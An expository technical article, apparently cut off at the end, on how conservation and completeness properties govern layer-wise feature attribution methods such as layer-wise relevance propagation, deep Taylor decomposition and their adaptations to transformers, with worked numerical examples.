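# How conservation and completeness axioms let layer-by-layer neural attributions chain together

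## What it takes for attributions to add up and to chain

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the prediction is a score for a class such as "cat". Each pixel gets a number, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. Some attribution methods use only the inputs and the output. Others start at the output and work back through the network one layer at a time, under a rule that no credit may appear or disappear. This rule guarantees that the final numbers add up to the right total, but it does not by itself guarantee that an input with a large number had a large effect on the output.

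### Networks, credits and references

A feed-forward network is a loop-free graph of simple operations. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, sums them, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function of one variable. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The last unit produces the output f(x). If a network has many outputs, the analyst picks one.

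An attribution, or credit, is the number a method assigns to an input, a hidden unit or an edge for its share in that one output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it relative to a second input x′, which they call a baseline and which is called the reference here. They do this because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. For images, they suggest using a black image as the reference.

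Attributions depend on the choice of reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026), a taxonomy that draws on 105 works, illustrates this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the straight line from reference to input, gives each input a credit of ½ if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), the credits are 0 and 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in f from a different reference. The taxonomy sorts all local additive attribution methods by five choices: the reference, the value function (what it means for a feature to be absent), the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations, and the conservation rule.

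One more quantity needs no theory of credit at all. The ablation effect of an input or unit is the change in the output when one sets it to its reference value and recomputes the rest:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

Ablation effects are measurements, so they don't have to sum to the output. In the product example with reference (0, 0), zeroing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input has an ablation effect of 1. The two effects sum to 2, twice the output.

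### Adding up, conserving and chaining

**Completeness** is the property that the credits of all inputs sum to the output f(x), or to the difference f(x) − f(x′). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) lists efficiency, summation to delta and conservation as synonyms. Using "conservation" this way can be misleading, because conservation inside the network requires more than a correct sum at its inputs. The two totals also differ unless f(x′) = 0, a condition that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) states explicitly.

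**Local conservation** is the property that each unit passes back exactly the credit it received. Write Rₖ for the credit of unit k and rᵢₖ for the part of it that k passes to its input i. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, state it with two equations:

- Rᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ (a unit's credit is the sum of what arrives from the units it feeds)
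- Rₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ (a unit hands on all of its credit)

Completeness follows at once. Sum the second equation over a layer, swap the order of summation, and apply the first:

Σₖ Rₖ = Σₖ Σᵢ rᵢₖ = Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ

If each unit passes all its credit to its inputs in the layer below, neighbouring layers have the same total credit, however each unit splits its credit. The output starts with credit f(x), so repeating this step down to the network's inputs gives them credits that sum to f(x). If a rule assigns some credit to a bias, the bias has to count as an input, or the credits won't sum to f(x).

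A method can be complete without conserving credit at each hidden unit. For example, a method that gives the whole output to the first input and nothing to the others is complete, but it doesn't assign credit to hidden units at all. Equal layer totals don't guarantee conservation at each unit either. Suppose two hidden units hold credits of 8 and −5, and the first passes back 5 while the second passes back −2. Both layers total 3, yet neither unit passes back the credit it holds. Bach and colleagues begin with equal layer totals and then adopt the stricter unit-by-unit condition as their definition.

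**Chaining** means combining credits computed separately for each layer or part to get end-to-end credit. Ordinary derivatives chain because the derivative of the output with respect to an input is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the derivatives along each path. Credit can chain in the same way. If sᵢₖ = rᵢₖ/Rₖ is the share of k's credit that goes to i, the shares for each layer form a matrix. Local conservation makes each column of these matrices sum to one, and the columns of their product then also sum to one. The shares can therefore be computed separately for each layer and multiplied together, and total credit is conserved however many layers there are.

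Chaining does not need conservation, though. Derivatives chain in every network, but in most networks their products with the inputs do not sum to the total that conservation requires.

### A network on which nobody disagrees

Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with no biases and no nonlinearities:

- h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂
- h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂
- f = 2h₁ − h₂

At x = (2, 1) the hidden units are 4 and 5, and the output is 8 − 5 = 3. The reference is zero throughout.

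We work backwards from the output, splitting credit in proportion to what each term contributed. The output's 3 divides into 8 for h₁ and −5 for h₂. The two inputs contribute 2 and 2 to h₁, so its 8 divides into 4 and 4. They contribute 6 and −1 to h₂, so its −5 divides into −6 and 1. The first input ends with 4 − 6 = −2 and the second with 4 + 1 = 5, which sum to the output, 3.

Multiplying each input by its derivative gives the same credits. The paths from x₁ to the output have products 1 × 2 and 3 × (−1), which sum to −1, and multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives −2. For x₂ the derivative is 5, and multiplying by x₂ = 1 gives 5. Ablation also gives these values. Setting x₁ to zero makes the output 5, so the effect of x₁ is 3 − 5 = −2. Setting x₂ to zero makes the output −2, so the effect of x₂ is 3 − (−2) = 5. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based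 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for linear models the same attributions result from gradient × input, integrated gradients, one form each of layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, and one-at-a-time ablation.

Even here, conservation alone would not have produced these numbers. The network is equivalent to the single layer f = −x₁ + 5x₂, whose two terms are −2 and 5. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. It gives the inputs 6/7 and 15/7, which sum to 3 as required, but both are positive even though the first input lowered the output. They offer the rule as a warning that a decomposition can conserve credit and still mean little.

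A single bias is enough to end the agreement. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider one ReLU with a bias of −10. At x = 12 it outputs 2. The derivative is 1, so derivative times input assigns 12 to x and −10 to the bias. Raising x from a reference of 0 to 12 increases the output by 2, and the ablation effect is also 2.

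Attribution methods can disagree on a nonlinear network even when it has no biases. For example, a small bias-free network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) with reference zero, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of it to x₁, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, while the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order of switching inputs from reference to actual value, gives ½ to each. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Ablation gives 1 to each input. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, consistent with a result in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that the method reduces to gradient × input when activations are piecewise linear and biases are included in the calculation.

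### Gradient × input and Euler's identity

Gradient × input gives each input xᵢ the attribution xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ. Ancona and colleagues explain the multiplication by xᵢ with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final $115,000. The ranking reverses because the derivatives measure the effect of a small change, while the products measure how much of the total came from each investment.

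Whether gradient × input adds up depends on how f responds when all inputs grow together. A function is homogeneous of degree k if f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for every α > 0. Differentiate both sides with respect to α:

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = kαᵏ⁻¹ f(x)

Setting α = 1 gives Euler's identity, valid wherever f is differentiable:

**Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x)**

The product x₁x₂ has degree 2, and at (1, 1) its gradient × input credits are 1 and 1, twice the output.

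When the degree is 1, the credits sum exactly to f(x), so completeness holds. ReLU networks without biases have degree 1, since doubling the input doubles every sum and every ReLU output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that for any function of degree k ≥ 1, integrated gradients from a zero reference equals gradient × input divided by k for each input. The two methods therefore coincide on bias-free ReLU networks. Their theorem corrects Sarpong and Commey's claim that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when f is linear. For example, the min function above is nonlinear, but its credits of 1 and 0 sum to its output.

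For a function of degree 0, the gradient × input credits sum to zero. Hesse and colleagues do not treat this case, but the differentiation above covers it. Such a function does not depend on the overall scale of its input. One example is the ratio x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.75 at (3, 1). Its derivatives there are 1/16 and −3/16, so the credits are 3/16 and −3/16, which sum to zero instead of 0.75. The same happens with any operation that divides a vector by its own length.

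### What to hold fixed

Once biases and nonlinearities are in play, a method has to give something up, and researchers disagree about what is worth keeping.

Bach and colleagues keep the credit, which they call "relevance", at every unit. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output itself. They define the method by the two conservation equations and leave the splitting rule open, so many algorithms fit the definition.

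Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, instead passes back differences from a reference. It runs the network on both the actual input and the reference input, then explains the change in the output by the changes in the units. It uses multipliers, each the ratio of the credit for a change to the size of that change. Multipliers chain across layers as derivatives do, by summing over paths.

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) assigns credit to the edges of a graph that includes both the causal relations among the input variables and the model itself. It requires the credits on every cut to sum to f(x) − f(x′), where a cut is a set of edges that separates the graph's inputs from its output. In the linear network, the edges from h₁ and h₂ to the output form one cut, and their credits of 8 and −5 sum to 3. The edge from h₁ to the output (8) and the two edges into h₂ (−6 and 1)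 form another cut, which also sums to 3.

Sundararajan and colleagues hold that credit should not depend on a network's hidden layers. They ask for implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, because training can settle on either of two sets of weights for one function. They also ask for the dummy property, which gives zero credit to a variable that never affects the output. They argue that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation both violate implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey instead rate both methods as conditionally invariant, DeepLIFT under one of its rules and layer-wise relevance propagation under its standard rules on specific families of architecture.

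*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive, argues that it leads to a contradiction if one drops the reference, and keeps only linearity from the earlier axioms.

The remaining option is to trust only interventions. Ancona and colleagues grant that perturbing an input directly estimates its marginal effect, whereas the output of a backward pass is hard to relate to any change in the prediction. But removing inputs one at a time can miss redundant ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, both inputs to a logical OR are on. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time ablation credits neither, although the output is 1. A defender of interventions can reply that one should then remove both together, and that no list of single numbers would have predicted every such result anyway. Ancona and colleagues prove a version of the second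 point for the five methods they compare. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods assigns credits that sum, for every subset of inputs, to the effect of removing that subset, because one number per input cannot represent interactions.

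## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the output back as a fixed total

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output score as a quantity to divide up. Bach and colleagues consider a classifier whose score is positive if an image contains the object and negative if it doesn't, so a score of zero means complete uncertainty. A pixel's relevance is its contribution to moving the score away from zero. Local conservation ensures that the whole score reaches the pixels.

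### The case for redistributing the score

The case for the method starts with Bach and colleagues' observation that the derivative at x has no direct relation to the value f(x). If the score is 8, an explanation should account for all 8. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, add that conservation lets the sum of the relevances be read as the total evidence at the output. They also want each relevance to depend on both the feature's value and the model's use of it, and its sign to show whether the feature supports or contradicts the decision. In a linear model, the products wᵢxᵢ meet all these requirements, while the derivative wᵢ meets none of them because it is the same for every image.

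The method then extends the linear case to a network one unit at a time. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies an activation function of one variable to it. The method divides the unit's relevance using only the terms of the sum. The activation function matters only indirectly, because it determines the unit's activation and so the relevance the unit receives from above. The method therefore works on units whose activation functions have kinks or even jumps, needs no second input for comparison, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. However, as Samek and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to work with the network's internals and design a suitable rule for each kind of layer, which is hardest for attention and normalization.

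### How much conservation determines

Conservation alone determines very little about how relevance is distributed, as Bach and colleagues concede with their example of a rule that keeps the total but ignores the signs of the terms. A unit with n inputs has n relevance shares but only one conservation equation, so n − 1 shares remain free. In one of Bach and colleagues' classifiers for handwritten digits, every unit in the first hidden layer takes 784 pixels as inputs, which leaves 783 shares free per unit. Dividing each unit's relevance equally among its inputs would conserve relevance everywhere while ignoring both the weights and the image. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, make the same point with a heatmap that spreads f(x) evenly over all pixels. It has the right total and no negative values, but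 it carries no information about where the object is.

Bach and colleagues suggest adding an ordering condition. If a unit's relevance and its weighted sum are both positive, the larger of two positive contributions should receive at least as much relevance as the smaller. This still allows equal division unless the larger contribution must receive strictly more, and it doesn't fix the actual values. They leave further choices to the user or to the needs of a particular problem. They also list the procedure's greediness as a weakness, which no choice of rule obviously fixes. Because the procedure settles one layer before moving to the next, some relevance may reach a dead end in the lower layers and scatter at random.

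### The rules and the proof

Unit i has activation aᵢ (for a pixel, its value) and contributes zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ to unit k. Unit k's full sum is zₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ + bₖ, where bₖ is the bias. As before, Rₖ is the relevance of k and rᵢₖ is the part that goes to i.

The basic rule, now usually called LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

rᵢₖ = (zᵢₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

To prove conservation, let the bias take its share on the same terms, (bₖ / zₖ) Rₖ. Then everything that leaves the unit adds up to

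Σᵢ (zᵢₖ / zₖ) Rₖ + (bₖ / zₖ) Rₖ = ((Σᵢ zᵢₖ + bₖ) / zₖ) Rₖ = Rₖ

The proof requires zₖ ≠ 0. This doesn't restrict the result for ReLU networks, because a unit with zₖ ≤ 0 outputs zero, contributes zero to every unit above it, and so has no relevance to divide. Applying the result layer by layer shows that f(x) equals the relevance of all pixels plus that of all biases in the network.

That last term is the first leak. Anyone who draws a heatmap of the pixels leaves the biases out, and the inputs of each unit receive only

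Rₖ (1 − bₖ / zₖ)

For an active unit with a positive bias, the relevance passed to the inputs sums to less than Rₖ, the unit's own relevance. With a negative bias, it sums to more. Bach and colleagues describe the bias as absorbing or injecting relevance, and they suggest redistributing that relevance over the inputs if necessary. One can also drop bₖ from the denominator, so that the relevance passed to the inputs sums to Rₖ. Samek and colleagues write the conservation equation with an "approximately equal" sign because of the biases.

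**Epsilon.** LRP-0 misbehaves if positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1, contributions of 4 and −3.99, and no bias. Its sum is 0.01, so its inputs receive 400 and −399. The total is right and the individual numbers are useless. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε > 0 to the size of the denominator:

rᵢₖ = zᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

With ε = 1, the inputs receive about 3.96 and −3.95. These values are reasonable individually, but they sum to 0.01, so the stabilizer has removed 99 percent of the relevance. In general, a fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of the relevance remains, including the share assigned to the bias, and the losses compound from layer to layer.

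Bach and colleagues applied the rule with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 to a pretrained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The small value gave the most detailed heatmaps and the most negative relevance, while the large one gave coarser and more positive heatmaps. They attribute this to ε suppressing units whose contributions nearly cancel, which generate much of the negative relevance. They describe this as a qualitative argument, checked on a few images. They left the stabilizer out on their larger digit networks because it loses some of the relevance being passed back.

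**Gamma.** Another way to tame cancellation is to enlarge the positive weights. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, write the gamma rule as

rᵢₖ = aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) · Rₖ

where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0 with the bias left out. As γ grows, the negative weights matter less and less. Eberle and colleagues use the rule to explain why a network judges two images similar, by assigning relevance to pairs of features. They prove that their paired version conserves relevance in ReLU networks with zero biases, and they report better explanations with γ above zero, in a test on an artificial similarity task whose correct explanation they knew.

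**Alpha-beta.** This rule handles the two signs separately. Let zₖ⁺ be the sum of the unit's positive contributions and zₖ⁻ the sum of its negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign. Then

rᵢₖ = (α zᵢₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β zᵢₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Each of the two ratios sums to one over the inputs and the bias, so the total is (α − β)Rₖ = Rₖ. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so their choice of α = 2 and β = −1 is α = 2 and β = 1 in the form above. With these values, the negative relevance leaving a positive-relevance unit is always half the size of the positive relevance, whatever the real balance of contributions. If a unit has no negative contributions, zₖ⁻ is zero and the second ratio is undefined. Code that replaces the ratio with zero would pass on 2Rₖ, doubling the relevance of that unit.

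**Z-plus.** With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count:

rᵢₖ = zᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ zₕₖ⁺ · Rₖ

This is the form without the bias. If the output score is positive, every relevance in the network is then positive or zero.

Apart from epsilon, all these rules conserve relevance simply because their shares sum to one. Since conservation holds at each unit separately, a user can combine rules, such as LRP-0 near the output, gamma in the middle and z-plus below, and still conserve the total. This is convenient for chaining, but it also increases the number of admissible answers. The image network VGG-16 has 16 layers, so choosing among five conserving rules at each layer gives more than 150 billion combinations that conserve the total.

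### One unit by hand

For example, a ReLU unit might have a bias of 1 and two inputs, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 2 and −2. The inputs contribute 4 and −2, so the unit outputs 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. We also set its relevance to 3, as it would be if this were the output unit.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Bias | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias counted | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | 6 | −3 | none | 0 |
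| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gamma, γ = 1, bias left out | 4 | −1 | none | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, bias counted | 4.8 | −3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Z-plus, bias left out | 3 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Z-plus, bias counted | 2.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Every row except epsilon accounts for the full 3. The first input's relevance ranges from 2.4 to 6, and the second's from −3 to 0. Under z-plus, the second input gets 0, the same as an input with no connection to the unit, although it lowered the unit's output by 2.

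Bad parameter choices can also satisfy conservation. To illustrate their conservation law, Bach and colleagues set both α and β to ½ in their own notation. Here, that would give the inputs 1.2 and 1.5 and the bias 0.3, so the input that lowered the unit's activation would receive more than the input that raised it. They did not use these values for their heatmaps, but the conservation equation does not rule them out.

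Setting the first input to zero lowers the sum to −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 instead of 3. Setting the second to zero raises the output from 3 to 5. The ablation effects of the two inputs are therefore 3 and −2. No row of the table has both numbers, and no row that assigns all the relevance to the two inputs could, because their relevances must sum to the output of 3, and the ablation effects sum to 1.

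### Deep Taylor decomposition: a reason to prefer one rule

Montavon and colleagues, several of whom helped invent the method, concede that the choice among the rules had been mainly heuristic. They developed deep Taylor decomposition to try to derive the rules from calculus.

The starting point is a first-order Taylor expansion. Choose a root point x̃, an input at which f(x̃) = 0. Then

f(x) = Σₚ ∂f/∂xₚ(x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + higher-order terms

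and the relevance of pixel p is its term in the sum. The root is a reference that has to satisfy a condition. In their illustration, f detects buildings and the root is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference x − x̃ contains only the building.

Expanding a whole deep network this way works poorly. Finding the nearest root is an optimization problem that takes a lot of computation and may have no reachable solution. Samek and colleagues add that a high-dimensional input space has many roots, few of which resemble real images, and that the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Higher-order terms can also dominate, as they do for the product x₁x₂ near the origin, where the inputs affect the output only jointly.

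So Montavon and colleagues expand each unit separately. They treat the relevance of a unit as a function of the activations one layer down, find a point at which that function is zero, and credit each input with its slope times its distance from that point. For the unit above, the relevance is max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). Every point on the line 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0 is a root, and each root x̃ gives the two inputs credits of 2(2 − x̃₁) and −2(1 − x̃₂). These always sum to 3, and several of the rules reappear as choices of root:

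| Root | Credits | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 3 and 0 | z-plus, bias left out |
| (1.25, 1.75) | 1.5 and 1.5 | w² |
| (0, 0.5) | 4 and −1 | gamma, γ = 1 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 6 and −3 | LRP-0, bias left out |

The w² rule is new here. It uses the root nearest to the input, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, wᵢₖ² / Σₕ wₕₖ². LRP-0 with the bias counted corresponds to an expansion at the origin, which is not a root because the unit outputs 1 there. That output equals the bias's share.

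The root (−1, −0.5) contains negative activations, which no ReLU in the layer below could have produced, so Montavon and colleagues would exclude it. For hidden layers they recommend the z-plus rule, whose root keeps the inputs with negative weights as they are and shrinks the others until the relevance reaches zero, so no activation becomes negative. They use the w² rule if the inputs can take any real value. For pixels, which lie between a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ, they derive a third rule, zᴮ. It subtracts from each contribution the lowest contribution that pixel could make, which gives wᵢₖ(xᵢ − lᵢ) for a positive weight and wᵢₖ(xᵢ − hᵢ) for a negative one. Both are positive or zero, so the pixels' shares are too.

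The derivation assumes that no bias is positive. An active unit then has at least one positive contribution, so the denominator of z-plus cannot be zero. The unit in the example violates this assumption, and its z-plus root exists only because the second input's negative contribution is larger in magnitude than the positive bias. Pretrained networks often violate it too. For those, Montavon and colleagues add positive biases to the denominator and assign them a share of the relevance, as in the last row of the first table.

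Going beyond one layer takes a further approximation, because the relevance of a hidden unit depends on everything above it. If the layer above uses z-plus, the relevance of unit k has the form

Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺ Rₗ / Σₕ aₕwₕₗ⁺

The factor cₖ changes with the activations, but Montavon and colleagues argue that it changes only weakly and treat it as a constant. The relevance is then an ordinary ReLU unit times a constant, which cancels out of the shares, so the one-layer rules apply again. They also try training a small model to predict each unit's relevance and then decomposing that model. This is slower and conserves relevance up to the error of the fit.

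They tested the scheme on images of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if at least one digit was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. A single Taylor expansion at the nearest root lost a large part of the output on the way to the pixels. Deep Taylor decomposition lost none in a network with one hidden layer, and none in a deeper network when it used the constant-factor approximation. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence that the right pixels received the relevance, since dividing the relevance equally would also have lost none. The heatmaps put most of the relevance on the correct digit, which is better evidence, although this was judged only by eye.

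### The objection that any answer has a root

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory does not select any rule. They looked for a fault in the derivation to explain why heatmaps made with z-plus hardly react to changes in a network's deeper layers.

In the example unit, the point (5.5, 6) is a root with positive coordinates, yet it gives the inputs credits of −7 and 10. More generally, if no weight is zero, any credits c₁, …, cₙ that sum to the unit's relevance can be produced by a root, the point with coordinates x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − cᵢ/wᵢ. Restricting the root to positive activations rules out only some of these divisions.

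Montavon and colleagues prefer nearby roots, which could narrow the choice, but z-plus does not use the nearest one. In the example, the nearest root is (1.25, 1.75), which has positive coordinates and gives the inhibiting input half the relevance. Z-plus uses the nearest root along a particular line segment, which Montavon and colleagues choose because it is easy to search. Sixt and Landgraf report that a later overview of the method instead recommends a mixture of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma, on grounds they find vague, and advises asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. They contrast this with the Shapley value, which follows uniquely from four axioms, a kind of result that deep Taylor decomposition lacks.

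Their main theorems concern applying the recursion exactly, without the constant-factor shortcut. Each step down differentiates the relevance function of the layer above. That function contains the root points, so the derivative depends on whether the roots move when the activations change slightly.

If they don't move, the relevance of the input comes out as

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. With a root at zero and R(0) = 0, this is gradient × input, so the recursion leads back to the plain gradient that it was meant to improve on.

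If the roots move, their rate of change affects the result. Suppose a unit has activation a = 2 and relevance a − ã(a), where ã is its root. A constant root ã = 1 gives a relevance of 1, and so does the moving root ã = 2a − 3. But the slope of the relevance is 1 with the constant root and −1 with the moving one, so if both cases use the same root point one layer down, the credits there have opposite signs. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. Their definition is somewhat more permissive than the original because it does not require the relevance to be zero at the root. Adding that requirement would restore the totals, but it would not further restrict how they are divided.

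They also question whether the expansions are valid. A ReLU network is linear within patches of its input space, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same patch as the input. They prove that the recursion cannot enlarge the patches, and the rules do not keep the roots inside them. A negative bias doesn't solve this, although it was supposed to make the origin a safe root. A unit with a bias of −1 outputs zero at the origin, but its slope there is also zero, so the origin lies in a different patch from any input that activates the unit.

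To check this, they built a three-layer network with ten units per layer, random weights and no positive biases, and drew 1,000 inputs. They computed the roots for LRP-0, gamma, w² and z-plus and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Under every rule, some roots had a different gradient and so lay in the wrong patch. Some roots also left the network's output unchanged, so they cannot account for it. A tiny, untrained network is enough to refute a guarantee, which was their aim, but it doesn't show how often the assumption fails in a trained network. They expect worse results there, since the number of patches can grow exponentially with depth. Smooth activation functions would remove the patches, but every layer would then add another order of derivatives.

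Eberle and colleagues gave a partial defence before the objection appeared. They show, for their paired version, that the relevance at each layer is a product of activations and a factor that is locally almost constant. If that carries over to the ordinary rules, treating cₖ as a constant is reasonable for small changes in the activations. But the roots are often not close by, and in the three-layer test some of them were already too far away.

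A defender can also keep the rules without deriving them from deep Taylor decomposition. Bach and colleagues defined the method before that theory existed, and z-plus conserves relevance whether or not its roots are valid. This defense seems right, but it gives up the theoretical justification for using a particular rule. If z-plus and every competing way of dividing the total have a root, then the theory gave no way to foresee heatmaps that ignore the deeper layers, and the case for a particular rule has to come from testing it on networks.

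## Keeping the total fixed in residual networks and transformers

The rules so far apply to one kind of unit, a weighted sum followed by a function of one variable. Residual networks and transformers also contain operations that don't fit this form. A residual network adds a block's input to its output through a "skip connection". A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. Its attention layers mix these vectors using weights that depend on the vectors themselves, and its normalization layers rescale them. Vision transformers do the same with patches of an image.

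### Which operations change the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, locate the leaks by rewriting gradient × input as a propagation rule. If a layer computes outputs yⱼ from inputs xᵢ, the chain rule gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ/yⱼ) R(yⱼ)

Summing over i shows that each output yⱼ passes back its relevance times the factor Σᵢ xᵢ(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)/yⱼ. By Euler's identity, this factor is yⱼ's degree of homogeneity. It is 1 for weighted sums and ReLUs without biases, 2 for a product of two activations, and 0 for an operation whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its input.

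**Normalization.** Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, is almost of degree 0. It subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by the standard deviation, with a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Doubling the input x to layer normalization leaves its output y almost unchanged. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input keeps only a fraction ε / (Var(x) + ε) of the total attribution, where ε is the small constant added to the variance. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. The individual attributions can still be large, but the positive and negative ones almost cancel.

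**Attention.** The output for token j is a weighted average:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₕ exp(qₕⱼ)

The score qᵢⱼ is the product of a "query" vector, computed from token j, and a "key" vector, computed from token i. The softmax function on the right turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a full attention layer the weights multiply "value" vectors, which are linear functions of the xᵢ, so that extra step causes no trouble. With gradient × input, the total relevance of the tokens is

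Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ is the covariance between scores and vectors under the weights for token j. The first term is what the tokens would receive if the weights were constants. The covariance enters twice because the score depends on both the query and the key. Ali and colleagues state this result for centred scores and vectors, but the general expression in their appendix reduces to the same covariances without that assumption.

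**Smooth activations.** Many transformers replace the ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that is not homogeneous. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so gradient × input passes back 1.29 times the relevance it receives. The usual fix is to assign all the relevance to the function's single input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers omitted this step and applied their special rules only inside attention blocks.

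Skip connections are additions, so they keep the total, but we have to choose how to divide relevance between the two branches. Because positional encodings supply token order, we also have to decide which quantities count as inputs.

### Treating the multipliers as constants

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor constant while they compute the explanation. Both operations then become linear, and LRP-0 applies:

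- R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₕ xₕpₕⱼ) R(yⱼ) for attention
- R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢcᵢⱼ / Σₕ xₕcₕⱼ) R(yⱼ) for LayerNorm

Here, for a vector of N numbers, cᵢⱼ is 1 − 1/N if i = j and −1/N otherwise. Blocking the gradient at the weights and the divisor, then running gradient × input, gives the same result. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, this took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input.

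The shares in both rules sum to one, so attention and LayerNorm conserve relevance exactly unless a denominator is zero. Conservation across the whole network is only approximate. Ali and colleagues compared the summed relevances with the output on SST-2 and on a version of MNIST that represents each handwritten digit as a graph. The sums followed the output closely, with small deviations that they attribute to biases. For gradient × input on MNIST, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

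The choice of what to hold constant is a convention. A token can affect an attention layer through the vector it contributes to the weighted average or by changing the weights. The attention rule holds the weights constant, so it gives a token no credit for changing them by supplying the query.

The LayerNorm rule is also partly arbitrary, as a two-number example shows. Let x = (5, 3) and ignore ε. LayerNorm returns y = (1, −1), and we let f = 3y₁ + y₂ = 2. Small changes in x don't change y, so gradient × input gives both inputs 0. The LayerNorm rule gives them 5 and −3, which sum to 2. If we subtract 2 from both inputs, the layer's output stays the same, and so do the ablation effects of 4 and 0, but the credits become 3 and −1. The rule therefore gives credit for a shared offset that the layer removes.

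### Following relevance into the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that holding the attention weights constant leaves the nonlinear part of attention unexplained. Their method also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. It keeps the epsilon rule for linear layers and adds the gamma rule in vision transformers, whose heatmaps are noisier.

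**Softmax.** They replace the function with its first-order expansion at the actual scores. If the softmax turns scores zᵢ into weights sᵢ, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

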